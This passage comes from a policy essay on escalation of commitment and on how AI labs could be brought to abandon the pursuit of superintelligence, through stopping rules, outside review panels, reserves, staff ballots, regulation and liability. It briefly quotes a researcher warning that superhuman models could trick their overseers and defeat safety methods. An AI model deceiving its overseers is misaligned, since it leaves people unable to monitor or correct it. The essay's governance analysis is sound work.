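Even a rule set from outside can fail to stop a project that narrowly misses it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave American business students the case of a company whose new valve had lost market share. In their assigned roles, some students had launched the valve themselves and others were new to it. Some heard that the valve had narrowly missed a required minimum market share, and others heard of no minimum. The table shows how many chose to continue.

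| | With a stopping rule | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% minimum, 23.75% achieved: launched it themselves | 77% | 67% |
| 25% minimum, 23.75% achieved: new to it | 69% | 35% |
| 10% minimum, 9.5% achieved: launched it themselves | 65% | 60% |
| 10% minimum, 9.5% achieved: new to it | 56% | 25% |

In the 10% version, the instructions said the company should end the project if it fell short, but most students given this rule continued anyway. Liang thinks the minimum became a target, which students who were close wanted to reach. The rule had the worst effect on newcomers, who would otherwise have been the most likely to stop. The study has limits, since the students were deciding about an imaginary valve and a minimum for sales is different from a limit on danger. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had only just missed the company's standard. The finding is still worth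 taking seriously, because a lab that keeps improving a model's safeguards until it passes will produce many near misses.

The labs' existing thresholds govern only how they pursue superintelligence. A rule for abandoning the goal would need a deadline as well as a threshold, because otherwise a lab could continue indefinitely by claiming that it was close to meeting the threshold. For example, a lab could promise to stop pursuing superintelligence and build narrower tools instead if, by the end of 2028, outside evaluators had not confirmed a method for detecting deception in models more capable than the people overseeing them. Results within the test's margin of error would count as failures, so the lab could not use a narrow failure to justify continuing.

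The objection to setting the rule now is that nobody knows which evidence will matter in 2028, and Anthropic did find its early thresholds hard to apply. The lab could allow amendments but have each one take effect only after a year. It could then still correct a bad rule, but the delay would prevent it from loosening the rule days before releasing a model, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

### New people to make the decision

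In the experiment by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, bringing in a new decision-maker reduced persistence slightly more than an imposed rule did. With both methods, persistence remained higher than in the control condition, in which 27 of 41 managers stopped.

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, their banks tended to set aside more money for expected loan losses and to write off more bad loans. Write-offs did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that the banks were simply dismissing managers for bad lending.

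Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* separates cause from effect more cleanly by looking at Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. Their successors also set aside more for bad loans, and they lent less. New chief executives may set aside more because they see the loans more clearly, or because they can still blame the losses on their predecessors. Either way, the bank acknowledges the losses. A new chief executive at an AI lab, however, inherits a profitable or fast-growing business and would gain nothing by declaring it a mistake.

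A 2022 laboratory replication found mixed evidence that transferring responsibility to newcomers reduces escalation, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation and found only conditional support.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues may have found why a newcomer is not always enough. They gave 142 business students and midlevel managers a case about a valve for truck engines. One group decided whether to launch the valve and then ran the product. Another group gave anonymous opinions about its prospects and then heard that they had spent the next two years on a different project. Both groups later learned that the valve was doing badly because of a production fault that nobody could fix, and that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing. Of the 130 participants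 in the final analysis, 68 still chose to continue.

In one experiment, participants who had made the decision to launch a product were not significantly more likely to persist with it, once the researchers accounted for what participants believed about the product. People who had merely thought it promising were just as likely to persist. They were slow to revise their opinion and attached less importance to whatever had disappointed them. The researchers therefore recommend that someone with no prior beliefs about the project decide whether to continue. The result does not show that responsibility never matters, because it comes from a single experiment in which everyone had thought about the product at least once.

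Almost everyone who understands AI well has an opinion about superintelligence, so a lab might do better with something like a jury. Its members would have experience weighing evidence about other dangers, such as aviation accidents or epidemics, and would hear AI experts as witnesses. They would know less than the lab's own scientists and could be misled by a confident one. But if the company asked such a panel whether to pursue superintelligence at all, it could reconsider the goal itself, which a new chief executive probably could not do.

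A newcomer may be unnecessary if people plan the project differently from the start. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented projects as real options, which give the right to continue later but no obligation to do so. People who had seen the project this way treated later bad news as worse and more important, and they escalated less than newcomers did. A lab could apply this by describing each large model as a way to learn whether to build the next, and by naming the events that would decide this. Describing the same model as a step toward superintelligence assumes that the lab will continue.

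### Outside reviewers and the wish to avoid them

Closer monitoring helps, but people change their behaviour to avoid it. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending at an organisation that monitored its lenders more closely and sometimes reassigned loans. Both measures reduced escalation of commitment. But some lenders avoided downgrading weak borrowers' risk ratings, because a downgrade would bring in their superiors, and increased their commitment to those borrowers.

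When a label such as "Critical" triggers a pause, a lab's staff are tempted not to apply it. OpenAI applied the label to Astra in 2026, but each pause makes the label harder to apply the next time. The best remedy is to have outsiders assign the rating and inspect some models that nobody has flagged.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two California bills that would help create outside assessors. Lehane writes that SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and that AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. He would prefer the federal government to require assessments, because it could set consistent standards for access to highly sensitive information. The assessors' independence would also depend on who chooses and pays them. If the lab does, they may hesitate to write a report that could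 lose them its business.

Reviewers can also examine how a lab's leaders reach their decisions, as Simonson and Staw's third technique suggests. The evidence that this helps has weakened. A close replication of their experiment found no effect from making people answer for how they decide, and neither did a second attempt with a stronger version and more participants. *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, by Moser, Wolff and Soucek, reports a more positive result. Student participants played a manager mentoring a trainee through eight rounds of mostly bad reports. Those who expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts were readier to give up on the trainee, mainly in the later rounds. The committee gave them a reason to gather information, which took time, and Moser and colleagues note that people become more committed while they search. A lab that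 must justify every decision could therefore spend years carefully studying the danger while building ever more capable models.

Evaluators today examine models and safeguards, so their work affects only how a lab pursues superintelligence, but their findings could also affect whether it does. If evaluators concluded that no known safeguard would work on the models a lab plans to build in two years, the lab would have a reason to drop those plans. No lab's policy requires its directors to ask evaluators whether safeguards would work on planned models, or to respond to the answer.

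### A review that has to argue for stopping

A lab could schedule a review of whether to keep pursuing the goal. The following design draws on the experiments and cases, but nobody has tested all of it together.

1. The review takes place every year on a fixed date, and also whenever a model reaches the lab's highest danger level.
2. A small team writes a detailed proposal for giving up superintelligence, with a budget, a product plan and a timetable. Its members think the lab should stop, and they can see everything that senior staff can see.
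3. A second team makes the case for continuing and has to say what evidence would change its mind.
4. A panel hears both. Its members own no shares in any AI company and have never taken a public position on the question.
5. The panel asks whether the lab should start this project today if it had not already begun, counting the risk to everyone and not only the return to the company.
6. The directors accept the panel's recommendation or publish their reasons for rejecting it. If they do neither by a set date, their authority to begin any larger training run expires.

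The team in the second step has to believe its own case. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported in 2001 that people who really disagreed with a group prompted more original thinking than people told to play devil's advocate. The fifth step borrows from Intel's thought experiment about a new chief executive, but adds the harm to outsiders that an imaginary successor might ignore. The last step matters most because pursuit of the goal would then stop if a divided or distracted board did nothing, whereas at present it continues.

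A compulsory review also deals with a problem shown in the experiments on sacred values, where people thought less of someone for thinking hard about a taboo trade-off. If the rules require the lab to discuss every March whether to give up pursuing superintelligence, no director has to risk that disapproval by proposing the discussion.

Such a review would be useful even if it always favoured continuing, provided the panel could have decided otherwise. The table assumes a 30% chance that the goal is too dangerous to pursue, and uses invented figures to compare a panel of large shareholders with a panel of outsiders.

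| | Advises continuing if the goal is acceptable | Advises continuing if it is too dangerous | Chance that it is too dangerous, given advice to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 95% | 85% | 28% |
| Outsiders | 90% | 30% | 12.5% |

Advice to continue from the shareholders barely changes the 30% chance that the goal is too dangerous, because they would probably have given it anyway. The same advice from the outsiders cuts that chance by more than half. If the outsiders advise stopping, the chance rises to 75%.

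Repeated reviews would also produce false alarms. If a panel had a 10% chance of wrongly advising a stop each year, and each year's error were independent, it would have a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five years. That is one reason to let directors reject the advice. They could also reject good advice, but they would have to put their reasons in writing, and customers, staff and legislators could read them.

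Reviews could also become routine. After four reviews in favour of continuing, managers may assign the job of arguing for stopping to whoever is least busy. Holding fewer, more thorough reviews would help, but if AI is progressing as fast as the labs say, a review every three years could come too late.

### Money and work after a stop

A lab will not seriously consider a proposal to stop if stopping would bankrupt it. Simonson and Staw's advice to make failure less threatening seems to fit this problem well, but Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a working organisation and found no support for the related idea of reducing the risk of failure.

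To illustrate a lab's options with invented figures, suppose it stops training more capable models but still owes $30 billion a year for computing power. After other costs, its existing models bring in $20 billion in the first year, and this income halves each year as rivals overtake them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | |
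| Shortfall with fixed contracts | $10 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion | $55 billion |
| Shortfall if the lab can cancel half after a year | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |

A right to cancel would save this lab $30 billion, although suppliers would charge for it. The lab could build up a reserve to cover the remaining cost of stopping. American nuclear plant owners have to provide for the cost of dismantling their reactors, and a regulator could require something similar of AI labs. Earmarking the reserve for stopping would also make it harder for directors to spend the money on the next training run.

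The lab would also need something to sell. It could reserve a fixed share of its computing power, say 10%, for specialised products in fields such as medicine or engineering that do not depend on ever more general models. To avoid DuPont's mistake with CFC substitutes, it would have to keep that share fixed even when stopping seemed unlikely. Liang similarly advises companies to show decision-makers the other projects they could fund, so that they do not judge a failing project in isolation.

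The managers of these products would also have a reason to argue for them. At present, nearly everyone with a large budget at a frontier lab has it because the lab is building more capable general models. A board would need money and alternative work to be able to give up pursuing superintelligence, though having them cannot make it consider doing so.

### Staff who think training should stop

Some employees at frontier labs are already debating whether to keep training new models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

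One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many current safety methods would then stop working. This concern applies to any model above a certain level of capability, so better safeguards on the next one would not resolve it. It is the clearest sign that some people inside the labs are questioning more than when to release the next model.

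The report doesn't show how common this view is. The sources were anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not represent their colleagues. Mills describes a debate among people inside and outside the companies but gives no sign that a board had discussed it. Several employees said their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, which suggests the debate had not gone far up the hierarchy.

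Much of it concerns a smaller step, keeping the most powerful models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but a company could still use the models to build stronger ones, and outsiders would know less about them. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither spokesperson addressed whether to train new models at all.

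Employees have power because the labs cannot easily replace them. OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar threat could press a board to stop pursuing superhuman AI. Individual resignations put much less pressure on a lab. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and then joined Anthropic. His departure drew attention to the problem, but it also moved his skills to another frontier lab.

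In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protections for staff who dissent. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who go public when other routes have failed.

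California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. These provisions would help someone who found that a safeguard had been switched off. They fit less well when an engineer believes that every safeguard is working but the company should still not build superintelligence, because that is an opinion about strategy rather than a report of a specific danger.

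Share ownership, by contrast, gives employees a reason not to question the goal. An employee with $4 million in shares who expects a permanent stop to cut their price by three-quarters would expect to lose $3 million if the company agreed to stop. They may persuade themselves that the danger is manageable, or keep quiet until they can sell. Anthropic's stock market listing let employees see each day how much money they had at stake. However, the company's shares rose when it announced its training delay, so caution does not always cost employees money.

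A lab could promise to buy back employees' shares at a price fixed before each goal review if the review led it to stop pursuing the goal. For 3,000 people with $4 million in shares each, that would cost $12 billion. Anthropic could afford this, but OpenAI would struggle. The offer would not persuade people who regard AGI as sacred, and it might anger them. It could also lead employees to favour stopping if they expected the share price to fall anyway, so the buyback price should be somewhat below the market price.

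Staff could have more direct influence through a secret ballot, run by an outside organisation, on whether the company should still pursue superintelligence. The result would not bind the directors, but they could no longer take staff's silence as agreement.

### Rules from California and Brussels

Governments can put more pressure on a lab than its employees can, but current rules mostly concern individual models. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they review risks before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This requirement covers the models that some employees want to keep internal. A breach can cost up to $1 million, which is trivial for these companies.

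The European Union's AI Act goes further. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and the European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, about as much as OpenAI was losing every 13 days in autumn 2026.

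A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This comes closer to a legal duty to stop than anything in California's law, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with both the Californian law and the European code, and covers loss of control among other risks. The company also says its existing Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the rules have partly turned a company policy into a public commitment.

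None of this governs the decision to pursue superintelligence, so a lab can comply fully for each model and keep its goal. The law could govern that decision if legislators prohibited superintelligence, or required a licence that regulators could refuse even when the safeguards looked good on paper. Lehane moves a little in this direction when he writes that a lab should slow capability growth if that is the only way to meet a shared safety standard, but he still assumes that development will resume once the lab meets the standard.

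### What directors may do and courts can order

Because OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, their directors could probably vote to give up the goal of building superintelligence. Delaware law protects a director's decision about how to balance profit against the public benefit if the decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A director who relied on a thorough goal review would be well placed to meet that test. Under the rules for public benefit corporations, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so even a director with a large stake could vote.

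The companies' stated purposes also leave some room to reconsider the goal. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly, and its directors could argue that extremely capable specialised tools are advanced AI. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is harder to reconcile with giving up AGI. Its board could, however, give up superintelligence without changing the mission. Either company would need its shareholders' approval to change its purpose.

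But the law permits such a vote without requiring it. At Anthropic, the trustees who elect most of the directors could choose people willing to vote this way. OpenAI's foundation could do the same, though that would put most of its own wealth at risk.

Lawsuits over past harm can affect the goal only indirectly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That year, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with him. Cases like these can make a company pay, delete data or change a product, but the judge has no reason to consider whether the company should build superintelligence.

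Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission as a nonprofit. That mission was to build AI for everyone's benefit, so enforcing it would change who controls the project and who profits from it, but would not end the project.

Litigation can help push a company to abandon a project. A fraud suit that threatened to bankrupt the Long Island Lighting Company was part of the pressure that led it to abandon its Shoreham nuclear plant. Anthony Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems. This would put similar pressure on AI labs before any harm occurred, because they would have to count possible harm to others as a cost of their own.

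Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab can lose only its own value, so its expected liability is $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, and an insurer that refused to cover superintelligence at any price would in effect stop the lab from building it. Nobody would be left to collect damages after human extinction, so a legislature would have to address that risk beforehand.
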